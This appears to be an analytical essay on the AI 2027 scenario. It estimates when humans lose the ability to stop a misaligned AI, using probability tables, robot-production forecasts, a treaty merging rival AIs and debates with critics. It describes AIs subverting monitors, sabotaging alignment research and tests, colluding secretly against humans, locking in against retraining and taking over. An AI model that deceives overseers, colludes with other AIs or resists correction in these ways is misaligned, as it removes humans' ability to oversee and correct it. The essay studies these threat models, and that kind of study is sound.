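By mid-2028 people are also losing the physical means to stop Agent-5, which completely controls OpenBrain's computing power and has fully subverted the monitoring system. It still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always grant it. OpenBrain has released Agent-5 to the public, and the United States and China are both building AI-run weapons factories. Some AI safety researchers admit that they were wrong, and even suspicious people often relax after long conversations with Agent-5.

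Illustrative figures show how the date depends on what counts as plausible.

| Date | Notice | Decide | Succeed | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 8.4% |
| December 2027 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.6% |
| Mid-2028 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The last month with a plausible chance is November if the threshold is 5%, and December or some point in early 2028 if it is 2%. The choice of December suggests that Kokotajlo and colleagues considered a small chance plausible.

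The chance of human control keeps falling after December partly because people treat each quiet month as proof that Agent-5 is safe. A quiet month is evidence against a reckless AI, which might have attacked by now, but almost none against a patient one, which would behave as well as a harmless AI until it was ready. By 2028 the doubters can only argue that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety case for Agent-5, and others reply that nothing bad has happened.

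The strongest reason to doubt the exact month is that the scenario covers 2027 month by month, then skips to the middle of 2028. December is the last month it describes in detail, so it was a natural place to put the warning. Some of the reasons for the warning apply a little later, since Agent-5 needs "a few months" to become a trusted adviser to most senior officials and learn everything important about the government. On that evidence, people might have had a small chance of keeping control until February or March 2028. Lifland's date for the point of no return is also less precise than a single month.

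## Robots and factories that no longer need people

In December 2027, Agent-5 depends on people for electricity and chips. If everyone died, it would keep running only until the power failed or the hardware wore out. The factories and robots of 2028 to 2030 end that dependence. They are a candidate for the point of no return because people can then no longer withhold anything Agent-5 needs.

### What an AI needs before it can do without people

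Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed a test of AI self-sufficiency in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Robots would have to repair the power stations and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, the AIs would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. An AI that killed everyone before it could do all this would not survive.

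Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a misaligned AI in the scenario could move against people as early as 2030, because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them. He expected AI to have automated most of the economy by about 2029. He also placed the whole scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

An AI needs to be self-sufficient to kill everyone, but not to take control. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly rule the world while people still did key physical work for them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology at Understanding AI, discussed how far the number of people an AI needs might fall before reaching zero. Cotra pointed out that once an AI needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, it could find or coerce that many. An AI's dependence on people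 protects them only while it needs so many that a general refusal to work would hurt it.

### The zones, from mid-2028 to early 2030

By mid-2028, Agent-5 has told the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons. It promises better ones within months. Commanders put aside their discomfort about letting weapons act without a person's approval.

In AI 2027, a few thousand undersea drones could follow enemy nuclear submarines and attack them all at once, and an AI commander beats every human strategist in wargames. Both systems weaken the nuclear threat that had helped to deter Agent-5 from a coup.

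Ajeya Cotra describes a world in which every country relies on a fully automated military and AIs could easily take over if they wanted to. She places this well past the point where AIs become minimally self-sufficient. In the AI 2027 race ending, the armed forces start handing control to AIs in 2028, while factories still need human workers.

America and China each set up special economic zones to arm faster, waiving most of their rules there and letting AI act as central planner. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move in for very high pay and a share of the profits, and Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building a factory. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods and weapons, but most of it builds more factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

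This early reliance on human workers is one of the more plausible parts of the story. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from the research group Forethought, puts AI-directed human labour before fully robotic factories because it requires no new machines. The group estimated that better-instructed workers could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again, for a combined increase of about tenfold.

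By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded, and investors who are now trillionaires help open new ones around the world. A few small industries still sell to the robot economy, for example by collecting old equipment for scrap. Consensus-1, which has replaced Agent-5, then expands into areas where people live. It covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels for about three months before it attacks.

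### How quickly machines could copy themselves

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a fully independent zone economy would double in about a year at the end of 2028. In an appendix, they note that the world economy doubles every twenty years or so and that China's has sometimes doubled in less than ten. They also point to Tesla's Shanghai factory, which produces about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each. That is 1.5 million tons of cars from a building that probably weighs well under a million tons. They think a year may be far too slow, since some plants and insects double in weeks.

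AI 2027 models its factory conversion on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. In the scenario, the conversion is about five times faster because superintelligent AIs direct it.

The car factory is a loose comparison because it assembles parts that other companies have made, while a self-copying economy would also have to produce steelworks, mines and chip plants. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, used the American government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated how fast the whole system could grow if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested what it produced. In his model, output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double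 every 20 months.

That result assumes 2017 production methods and no superintelligence, so it supports the scenario's growth rate on much weaker assumptions than the scenario makes. Forethought reached a similar figure with a cruder method. In 2022 American manufacturers added value equal to about half the worth of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running factories day and night under better management might cut that to one year.

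Neither estimate includes trade. In the scenario, the zones double in less than a year because they can buy from the human economy and strip it for parts. In its appendix, economic growth also speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 32) within a few years, which would shorten a 20-year doubling time to about seven and a half months.

### Counting the robots

Suppose the zones produce a million robots a month at the end of 2028, and that this rate then doubles every year. Over the 18 months to mid-2030 they would build

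(12 / ln 2) × (2^1.5 − 1) ≈ 32 million robots.

If the rate doubled every six months, the total would be

(6 / ln 2) × (2³ − 1) ≈ 61 million.

A doubling time of seven and a half months gives about 46 million. Even the largest total is small beside the billions of people who do physical work. But robots need no sleep or holidays, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), whose view of industrial growth the scenario's appendix broadly shares, estimates that a robot could work about five times the hours of a full-time employee. At that rate, 32 million robots would do the work of 160 million people, and 61 million the work of about 305 million.

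That wouldn't replace the human workforce, but it doesn't have to, because an economy that only sustains AIs needs no farms, schools or hospitals. We can only guess how many workers it would need. Cotra thinks tens of millions of people keep today's AIs running. Lee was unsure whether a modern civilisation needs millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of workers. The table shows when the robots built since the end of 2028 could do the work of 30 million, 100 million or 300 million people.

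| Workers the AIs need | Robots needed | Output doubles yearly | Output doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 6 million | June 2029 | May 2029 |
| 100 million | 20 million | February 2030 | November 2029 |
| 300 million | 60 million | February 2031 | June 2030 |

In four of the six cases, the AIs have enough robots before the attack in mid-2030. In one they have barely enough by then, and in the other they would need eight more months. The growth rate matters less than the number of workers, which nobody has measured. Cotra would like someone to map every human task behind AI and count how many people could disappear without affecting it.

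The table assumes that robots don't wear out, which favors the AIs. Lee doubts humanoid robots mainly because they need constant repair. If each robot lasted six months, only about 14 million would be working in mid-2030 with yearly doubling, and about 35 million with six-month doubling.

### Whether a million a month is realistic

A million robots a month is 12 million a year. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 33 million wheeled robots and 16 million drones in 2025. Factories therefore already make more than a million robots a month if every kind counts, but most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners, which can't do work such as maintaining a power station.

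Denain and Rivière considered what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027, about when Agent-5 arrives. They thought production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year was clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million was plausible, but more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. The scenario reaches 12 million two years earlier.

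The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that trade a motor's speed for strength at each joint. Putting every suitable reducer in the world into humanoids would supply about 500,000 robots a year, and the scenario needs 24 times as many. Denain and Rivière think production could rise 10 to 30 times under a demand shock, but that this would take about three years. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when builders hurry and at least two years in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant can take six to ten months. Zones that opened in mid-2028 would barely have finished their first factories by the end of the year.

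These estimates assume ordinary human managers and mostly leave out robots that help build more robots. The scenario relies on both superintelligent management and robot builders, so the two forecasts don't contradict each other. The gap between them is the extra speed that superintelligence has to supply. If it supplied none, and output reached a million robots a month only at the end of 2030, every date in the table would be two years later.

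Binder, who is more optimistic than Epoch about robots, also expects a slow start. He thinks robot production could reach tens of millions within a few years of AI matching human workers. But he expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand.

### The case that it would take decades

Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen. Cotra and Lee agreed that AIs might become clever enough much sooner, so they mostly disagreed about how quickly that cleverness would lead to working machinery.

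Lee's favourite example is Starship's sidewalk delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunches at four miles an hour. It worked well when he saw it on a university campus six years before the debate, and he expected to see such robots everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He can't think of a technical breakthrough that was missing, and suspects the robots need too much maintenance and earn too little. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but will still take years to spread. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable ones.

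He also thinks the AIs would lack knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

Cotra replied that companies have a strong incentive to train AIs on this kind of work, since chip factories already can't meet demand. She added that a more capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn from its mistakes. She thinks robots' bodies are less of an obstacle than their brains, and that superintelligent AIs might skip robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not by early 2036 and possible by early 2031. The scenario's date of mid-2030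 is early by her estimate.

Binder answers the diffusion argument differently, saying that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast of economic growth, but the delay matters a great deal to people trying to regain control. If the AI had to wait ten years for its robots, rather than the 30 months of the December 2027 example, a 1% monthly chance that people would turn against it would add up to 70%, and a 0.1% monthly chance to 11%. Over Lee's 50 years, even the 0.1% monthly chance would add up to 45%.

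Binder also argues that a few tasks machines can't do wouldn't hold back growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. But an AI that needs people for one task in 20 still can't survive without them. Lee expects AIs to keep needing people, because a cheap specialised robot with a human helper will often beat a humanoid that does everything. An economy could therefore grow explosively for years while the AIs running it still couldn't survive killing everyone.

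The scenario mixes Lee's two worlds. He thinks AI could direct a society of people wearing earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he hopes people wouldn't tolerate it. In the scenario, people accept the arrangement because the pay is excellent.

### Stopping the buildout in 2028

When the zones opened, people could have stopped them without understanding Agent-5. The failed monitoring system was supposed to reveal what the AIs were thinking, but factories are large enough for anyone to see. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of floor space, or roughly 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Agent-5 could falsify production records, so the government would have needed human inspectors to count the buildings and robots in person.

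The government also had several ways to act on what they found:

- It could have restored the rules it had waived and closed the zones.
- It could have limited the supply of reducers, which come from a few specialised manufacturers.
- It could have ordered or paid the construction workers to go home.

Until late 2028, any of these would have severely slowed the robots, because the zones still relied on human builders and on shipments from the ordinary economy.

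None of these limits would have removed Agent-5 from OpenBrain's data centres or from officials' phones. But it would still have needed millions of people, so killing everyone would have been suicidal for as long as the limits held. Keeping Agent-5 dependent on people was an easier goal than shutting it down, and officials could have pursued it without admitting they distrusted Agent-5, perhaps by saying they were protecting jobs.

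China was the obvious obstacle, since its AIs were urging its leaders to pursue the same buildout. Binder thinks even a joint American and Chinese ban would be hard to keep, because any other country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer within a few years. *AI 2040* includes negotiated limits on robot production and confines AI-run industry to zones that both sides can inspect. But its cap still lets production grow fourfold a year, which means doubling every six months, the faster of the two rates in the table. The inspections would therefore protect people more than the cap would.

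### Stopping it in 2029 and 2030

A year later the same measures would have done much less. Each month the zones bought a smaller share of what they needed from people, so an embargo that would have halted construction in 2028 might only have slowed it in mid-2029. By the end of that year it would have cut off little besides scrap metal. The government would by then have had to use force, and the AIs ran its best weapons. It would also have had to strike zones in many countries at about the same time, with forces that didn't depend on AI for orders, intelligence or maintenance.

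Most people wouldn't resist anyway, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, because by late 2029 the AIs have captured political institutions so thoroughly.

Consensus-1 still asks for permission to expand in early 2030, and people could in principle have refused. If it already had enough robots to survive alone, a refusal might only have brought the attack forward. If it didn't, as in the table's slowest case, it would have had a strong reason to keep people alive until robots could do the remaining jobs. In the meantime, people would have gone on working for an AI they couldn't remove.

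## The 2029 treaty that merges the two AIs into Consensus-1

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the robot zones have filled America and China with new weapons by 2029. These include insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, and nuclear missiles that are harder to shoot down. After a long debate in which AIs advise both sides, the two governments agree to stop the buildup and use AI peacefully.

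The treaty's central idea, which comes from the AIs themselves, is that Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, will jointly design a successor called Consensus-1. Both governments expect it to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. International monitors watch as America replaces the chips that run Agent-5 with chips that run Consensus-1, and China does the same.

The treaty ends the arms race, but it is a compromise between two misaligned AIs that would rather share the world than fight over it. Consensus-1 serves both of them. Agent-5 exists to serve Agent-4, the AI that OpenBrain's safety team tried to stop in October 2027, so Consensus-1 serves Agent-4 too.

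### What the monitors can confirm

Monitors can count chips and confirm that the new ones run the agreed AI, but they cannot determine its goals. OpenBrain had the same problem with its own models. It is worse in 2029 because two superintelligences designed both the AI and the hardware, so monitors who needed help understanding the design would have to ask one of them.

The slowdown ending includes almost the same treaty, dated July 2028, and describes it in more detail. Consensus-1's first priority is to enforce the treaty, ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. The new chips can run only Consensus-1, and chip factories switch to making only those chips. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace over several months, so that neither gains by backing out.

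### Why backing out gets harder

An appendix to AI 2027 considers a country that breaks the treaty when the replacement is 30% complete. That country would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs Consensus-1, along with all of its rival's infrastructure.

This works less well if one country is much stronger. Suppose China's strength is 1, America's is *k*, and both have replaced a share *r* of their chips. If strength depends only on chips, America still has the advantage when

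k(1 − r) > kr + 1

The table shows America's remaining strength against everything that would oppose it.

| Share replaced | Equal strength | America three times as strong | America seven times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 against 1 | 3 against 1 | 7 against 1 |
| 30% | 0.7 against 1.3 | 2.1 against 1.9 | 4.9 against 3.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 against 1.5 | 1.5 against 2.5 | 3.5 against 4.5 |

If the two countries are equally strong, cheating is a losing move almost from the start. A country three times as strong as the other keeps its advantage until a third of the chips have been replaced, and one seven times as strong keeps it until about 43% have. The weaker country is therefore exposed for the first few months. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest replacing the most important chips first, which would shorten that period.

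The design also makes secret cheating risky. Either country could hide a data centre full of old AIs, but once Consensus-1 runs most of that country's infrastructure, the new AI has to find and expose the site. The human-run inspections that China might have accepted in 2027 would have been much worse at this.

### A sound treaty or a trap

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that nobody today could build an AI that reliably follows a treaty. They think it would be easy once people had solved alignment, because an AI that reliably follows a Spec could follow a treaty instead. Two governments that distrusted each other could then make a deal, and no later leader could order the AI to ignore it.

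In the slowdown ending, the American AI, Safer-4, is aligned, but China's DeepCent-2 is not. DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 and offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs divide those resources roughly according to each side's power. They also write a public treaty that gives both governments almost everything they want and hides the private deal. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only the cover story.

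Around 2030, the AIs of China's leaders sabotage their attempt to suppress mass protests, and a drone-assisted coup removes them from power. They had accepted the same treaty, monitors and chips as the Americans, but the treaty worked for the Americans because Safer-4 was aligned with them.

In the race ending, neither country has an aligned AI, so the features that make the treaty reliable also leave both countries stuck with Consensus-1. If officials realised that it had the wrong goals, they could not retrain it, and the new chips would not run Agent-3 in its place. A secret data centre with an older, safer AI might have been a useful fallback, but Consensus-1 would treat it as a violation.

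### What people give up

Before the treaty, China and America could each switch off their own AI without the other's help. Their computers and weapons were separate, so a failure in one system, such as an AI lying to its government, did not automatically spread to the other. After the treaty, one AI runs both countries' systems, so a shutdown would have to succeed in both at once.

People also lose the only other AI that can understand Agent-5. DeepCent-2 recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance.

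Rivalry between AIs might protect people in another way. On AXRP, Filan described an argument by an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, that many AIs with different goals would need something like property rights to trade. If people were already part of that system, an AI might hesitate to kill them and take their property, because a better AI might later do the same to it. Lifland doubted this because intelligence has limits, so AIs would not expect better successors forever. He also thought that a few actors might determine the future early on, particularly if AI improved quickly. Even if Assadi is right, his argument does not apply to Consensus-1, which has no rivals.

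The treaty reduces human control less than it seems to, because the two AIs already agreed in 2028 to support each other against people. The countries' infrastructures remain separate after that agreement, but the AIs that run them are allies.

### Whether the two AIs would cooperate

Gatlen, who also doubted that Agent-4 could align its successor so quickly, finds the cooperation implausible, though he agrees that both AIs would gain from it, since even a weaker AI could do Agent-5 serious harm. For example, it could get China to bomb American data centres or persuade the world to shut both AIs down. He gives about a 70% chance that DeepCent's AI has enough leverage to make a deal worthwhile, ignoring the difficulties of negotiating.

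Gatlen questions whether the AIs could carry out the deal. If Agent-5 is much more capable, DeepCent-2 can't tell whether the successor will cheat it. He compares this to the lemon problem in economics, in which buyers who can't spot a bad used car won't pay full price for any car. DeepCent-2 might demand such a large share to cover its risk that Agent-5 would refuse.

Gatlen's own example suggests there would be room to bargain. He supposes that a fight would destroy both AIs 50% of the time, while Agent-5 would win 40% of the time and DeepCent-2 10%. Agent-5 would then gain from any deal that gave it more than 40% of the resources, so it could offer DeepCent-2 almost 60%. If DeepCent-2 expected to get nothing from a successor that cheated, it would accept that offer as long as it thought the successor had more than a 17% chance of honouring the deal (0.17 × 60% ≈ 10%). If Agent-5 offered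 only 20%, that chance would have to be more than 50%.

These figures depend on DeepCent-2 being able to threaten Agent-5. By mid-2028, Agent-5 is far beyond the best human experts in every field, and if it expected to win easily, it would have little reason to offer DeepCent-2 anything. People would gain little from this, because they would face Agent-5 alone.

Gatlen also thinks it would be very hard to merge the two AIs' values because they are entangled with their entire networks. He gives a 90% chance that copying Agent-5's values into another AI with more than 99% accuracy would take over a year. But Consensus-1 may not need copied values, because Kokotajlo and colleagues also describe a successor that obeys an agreed treaty. A rule that divides resources is much easier to write down than a set of values. Agent-4 avoided a similar problem by building Agent-5 to serve it rather than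 to share its goals.

Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery that deletes Agent-5 with 20% probability and DeepCent's AI with 80% probability. This would double each AI's chance of winning compared with a fight. He admits that neither could easily be sure the other was gone. Gradual replacement handles this better because each side can watch the other's chips being replaced before giving up all of its own.

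Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that the AIs don't trust each other and rely on the replacement process to make trust unnecessary. This addresses the worry that one side might back out halfway, but they don't explain how a weaker AI would check the successor's design. In the story the AIs cooperate, but Lifland was less certain. When he considered on AXRP whether several misaligned AIs could do so, he said "probably, but unclear", because it would depend on how similar their goals were. He also thought that Consensus-1 might be one AI in name but act like two.

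### Whether DeepCent-2 could have been an informant

DeepCent-2 might have exposed Agent-5 instead of cooperating with it. The best time to do so would have been early 2028, before the two AIs made their pact.

DeepCent-2 had a motive, since it would have become the strongest AI in the world if America had shut Agent-5 down. Suppose Agent-5 offered it a 20% share, and a failed attempt to expose Agent-5 would lead to the fight in Gatlen's example, which DeepCent-2 wins 10% of the time. If a successful attempt would give DeepCent-2 everything, exposing Agent-5 is the better choice when

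p + 0.1 × (1 − p) > 0.2

where *p* is the chance that the Americans shut Agent-5 down. That requires *p* to be above about 11%. The illustrative figure for December 2027 was 3.6%, so DeepCent-2 would have needed evidence good enough to triple it.

Even then, people would have been left with another misaligned AI. To avoid that, they needed both countries to shut down their AIs, and DeepCent-2 would have gained nothing from a shutdown.

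The Americans would also have had good reason to doubt a Chinese AI. Suppose officials thought there was a 30% chance that Agent-5 was misaligned. DeepCent-2 might accuse it 90% of the time if it was and 80% of the time if it was not, since the accusation would help China either way. Hearing the accusation would then raise the officials' estimate only to about 33%.

Evidence that people could check would have been far more useful. Suppose DeepCent-2 told engineers where to look for Agent-5's loopholes in the government's secure clusters, and the engineers had an 80% chance of finding one if Agent-5 was misaligned but a 2% chance if it was not. Finding one would raise the estimated probability that Agent-5 was misaligned to about 94%. But the scenario does not say that DeepCent-2 knew about the loopholes, and the engineers would have had to search without Agent-5's help.

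The slowdown ending shows how such a warning could fail, with the countries' roles reversed. In June 2028 American diplomats tell China, correctly, that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned. They offer to prove it if they can examine the model's weights, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer tests that China could run in its own data centres. China has older AIs build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, since it may have been running the data centres' security, but the talks make no progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that even excellent lie detectors for humans might not have helped, because China would distrust American ones and DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged Chinese ones.

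To use DeepCent-2 as an informant, the Americans would have needed a way to communicate with it that Agent-5 could not monitor. They would also have had to make it a better offer than Agent-5 could. Agent-5 could promise it a share of the future and build a successor to enforce that promise, while a government that wanted to shut it down could offer little more than a promise.

In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2's confession reaches the White House only because it confesses to an honest AI. Similarly, in the AI Futures Project's January 2026 scenario, a rival company's aligned model becomes convinced that Agent-4 is plotting. In the race ending, the Americans have no aligned AI of comparable ability, so DeepCent-2 never gave them a realistic chance to change course.

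### Whether the treaty changed the outcome

Refusing the treaty would not have restored human control. America and China would still have had AI-run armies, officials who relied on AI advice, and two AIs that had agreed to work together against people. A refusal would mainly have preserved the chance that the AIs' pact would collapse.

If the pact had a 10% chance of collapsing in a given year, and people could regain control in one collapse out of 20, the chance of recovery would be 0.5% a year. That is below any threshold used so far for a plausible chance, so the treaty would only have confirmed an outcome that earlier steps had settled.

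Someone who shares Gatlen's doubts might give the treaty more weight. If the pact had a 50% chance of collapsing without the treaty, and people could regain control after one collapse in five, refusing the treaty would have kept a 10% chance of recovery. A war between the AIs might have provided that chance, since both are destroyed in half of Gatlen's fights. But people would have had to survive the war, and they would have been no better off if either AI had won.

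Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that the pact holds, so the treaty comes late and has little effect on people's chances of survival. In their scenario, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, although Lifland thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill all humans.

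## The objection that governments and companies would stop in time

Most critics of *AI 2027* have attacked its dates. Another objection is that although AI could become dangerous, governments, courts and companies would step in, as they have with other dangerous technologies. The race ending is open to this objection until the end of 2027, because people could still have switched off OpenBrain's AIs before then.

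Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for trusting institutions in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by Knight Columbia in April 2025. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms and regulators take that long to adapt. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing, but they think people can stop a capable AI from acquiring dangerous power because people choose which decisions to hand over to it.

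Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project replied in July with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which called the disagreement "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, which would overturn most claims about what AI can't do.

### Public anger and Congress

Nuclear power is Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of the public stopping a technology. A public backlash badly weakened the industry in many places. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors, and a reactor accident mostly harms the country that built the reactor.

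OpenBrain is unpopular enough for something similar to happen. In July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove, a net rating of −35%, and in August it falls towards −40%. By October, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and Congress is issuing subpoenas. A politician could win votes by promising to stop it.

In AI 2027, the White House placates voters with job training and unemployment insurance, and points to a booming stock market, while it concentrates on beating China. This is believable, since governments often keep unpopular policies for years. Congress issues subpoenas, but it would struggle to stop the project. A law against using Agent-4 would need the President's signature or two-thirds of both houses, and support for stopping AI is strongest among opposition legislators. Congress could refuse to fund the defence contract,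 but OpenBrain also has private investors and paying customers.

The election calendar helps the White House more than any of this. Americans next elect a President and Congress in November 2028, almost a year after the last month in which humans plausibly still have control in the scenario. AI 2027 acknowledges that events in 2027 could run five times slower. The four months from the safety team's memo to the end of December would then become 20 months and last until the spring of 2029. That period would include the election, and public anger would have a real chance of changing the outcome. The reply to this objection therefore depends on the speed that Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

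### Regulators, courts and generals

Narayanan and Kapoor think strict safety limits already govern the most consequential uses of AI. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also list American industries, including meatpacking, steamboats and mining, in which companies once competed by neglecting safety. Those races ended when regulation made companies bear the costs of their negligence. More recently, the self-driving car company Cruise moved more aggressively than its rival Waymo but fell behind, partly because regulators revoked its licence.

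The AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals still have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures show how easily AI use spreads even when employers are cautious. They are weaker evidence that people are giving up control, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision.

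OpenBrain can avoid regulators more simply by using Agent-4 internally. Regulators inspect cars and medical devices that companies want to sell, but no agency in the scenario has to approve internal use. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would do little to change this, because the danger in the scenario arises during development and, apart from measures such as transparency requirements, both want regulators to focus on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it.

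To stop OpenBrain, a court would need to find that it had broken a law. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American state legislatures considered 700 AI bills in 2024. The AI Futures Project replied that most of these bills concerned issues such as bias, privacy and child pornography, and that as of July 2025 no bill aimed at catastrophic misalignment had become law. Courts could also hinder a slowdown. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the government tried to seize the data centres of companies that resisted. In the slowdown ending, the government's takeover of rivals' computing power makes up for lost time.

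Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, which is a large omission here because fear of Chinese weapons drives much of the race. The AI Futures Project argues that the armed forces depend on civilian AI companies, so military concerns will keep the government from restraining them. It cites contracts worth $800 million that the Defense Department signed in mid-2025 with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The scenario had placed such contracts in late 2026.

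Signing a contract is a much smaller step than letting an AI command weapons. Officers have good reasons to distrust a weapon that might disobey, and in August 2027 the fictional President wonders whether it is safe to connect AIs to military command networks. But OpenBrain doesn't need the generals' agreement to deploy Agent-5 in November. Their caution would matter more in 2028, when the armed forces start adopting weapons that act without human approval.

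### Accidents that come early enough

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would give an AI consequential work until it had done lesser work well. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Real accidents have also led to corrections. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor treat an AI that deceives its developers as another engineering problem. Developers can examine the AI's internals, and although advances in AI help AIs deceive, they also help developers detect deception.

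The AI Futures Project doubts that companies are this careful. In July 2025 the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. X briefly took it down, and after it returned, millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Both sides can use this example, since X acted within hours but its users learned almost nothing from the episode.

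Grok's failure was also easy to see and easy to blame on someone. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulators do much worse when a failure is neither. The cause of a car crash is usually clear, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, and regulators have been slow to act on them. Agent-4's sabotage is harder to see than either, because it consists of alignment research that should have been better, and at first the safety team's only evidence is the noise test and the probes.

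Even a large disaster might not make governments stop. Arguing against people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that after Covid-19 governments did not shut down gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has established that such research caused the pandemic. A disaster plainly caused by an AI would give governments a stronger reason to act.

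But accidents mostly come from careless AIs. An AI that knows what would alarm people avoids doing it, so the best warnings would come before September 2027, from Agent-3 and weaker systems. Governments and companies got some warnings of this kind in 2026, when AI agents broke rules.

People may also disagree about how to respond to an ambiguous warning. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They warn against drastic measures to address it. The AI Futures Project compares this position to early 2020, when people said there was "no evidence" that Covid-19 would cause a pandemic and therefore did not prepare. Someone who agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor could have voted either way on the Oversight Committee, because switching off a system that seems to be deceiving its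 makers is ordinary engineering, but giving up a national lead because of a speculative risk is the kind of drastic measure they oppose.

### Whether defences would improve too

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that the scenario gives one side superhuman technology but leaves everyone else's defences unchanged. In the scenario, people in 2029 can cure cancer and ageing, and Buterin asked why they would still be helpless against a virus.

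He estimated that better air could cut the transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, immediately telling people they are infected could cut it threefold, and stronger immune systems could cut it by another 1.5 times. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). A disease dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If a measles patient would infect about 15 others where nobody is immune, the three measures would bring that down to about 0.8.

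The scenario's weapons are harder to stop because they spread quietly. If nobody recognised the infection, the threefold reduction would disappear and each case would infect 2.5 others. Buterin's answer is equipment that sequences the genes of unfamiliar viruses in the environment, so his defence depends on that equipment being widespread and on the AI not having tampered with it.

He was similarly optimistic about computer security, since developers could use AI to find and remove bugs before releasing a program. He also thought officials could protect themselves from a persuasive AI by consulting another AI that was loyal to them and only slightly less intelligent. The whole public might not need such advisers, because a fairly small number of politicians, civil servants and programmers make the most important decisions.

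Commenting on Vitalik Buterin's essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a friendly AI and the company behind it could prepare countermeasures in time against any particular weapon. But in the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no friendly AI to do this. He thought nobody could build one until 2028, and by then Agent-5 might already be undermining whoever tried. He also conceded that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the story, perhaps more like a war than a single strike.

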